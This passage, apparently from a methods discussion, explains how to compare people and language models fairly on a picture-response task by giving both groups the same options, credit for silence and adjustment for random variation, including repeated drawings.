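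Finally, both groups need the same list of possible responses, the same credit for silence and the same adjustment for random variation. The adjustment is the hardest to arrange, because an experimenter can show a model the same drawing many times in fresh conversations, but a person may remember the earlier answer and repeat it. If the experimenter adjusts only the models' scores, the same inconsistency will count as rule-breaking in people and as noise in models. The experimenter can mix a few repeated drawings into a long series for both groups, or leave both sets of scores unadjusted.
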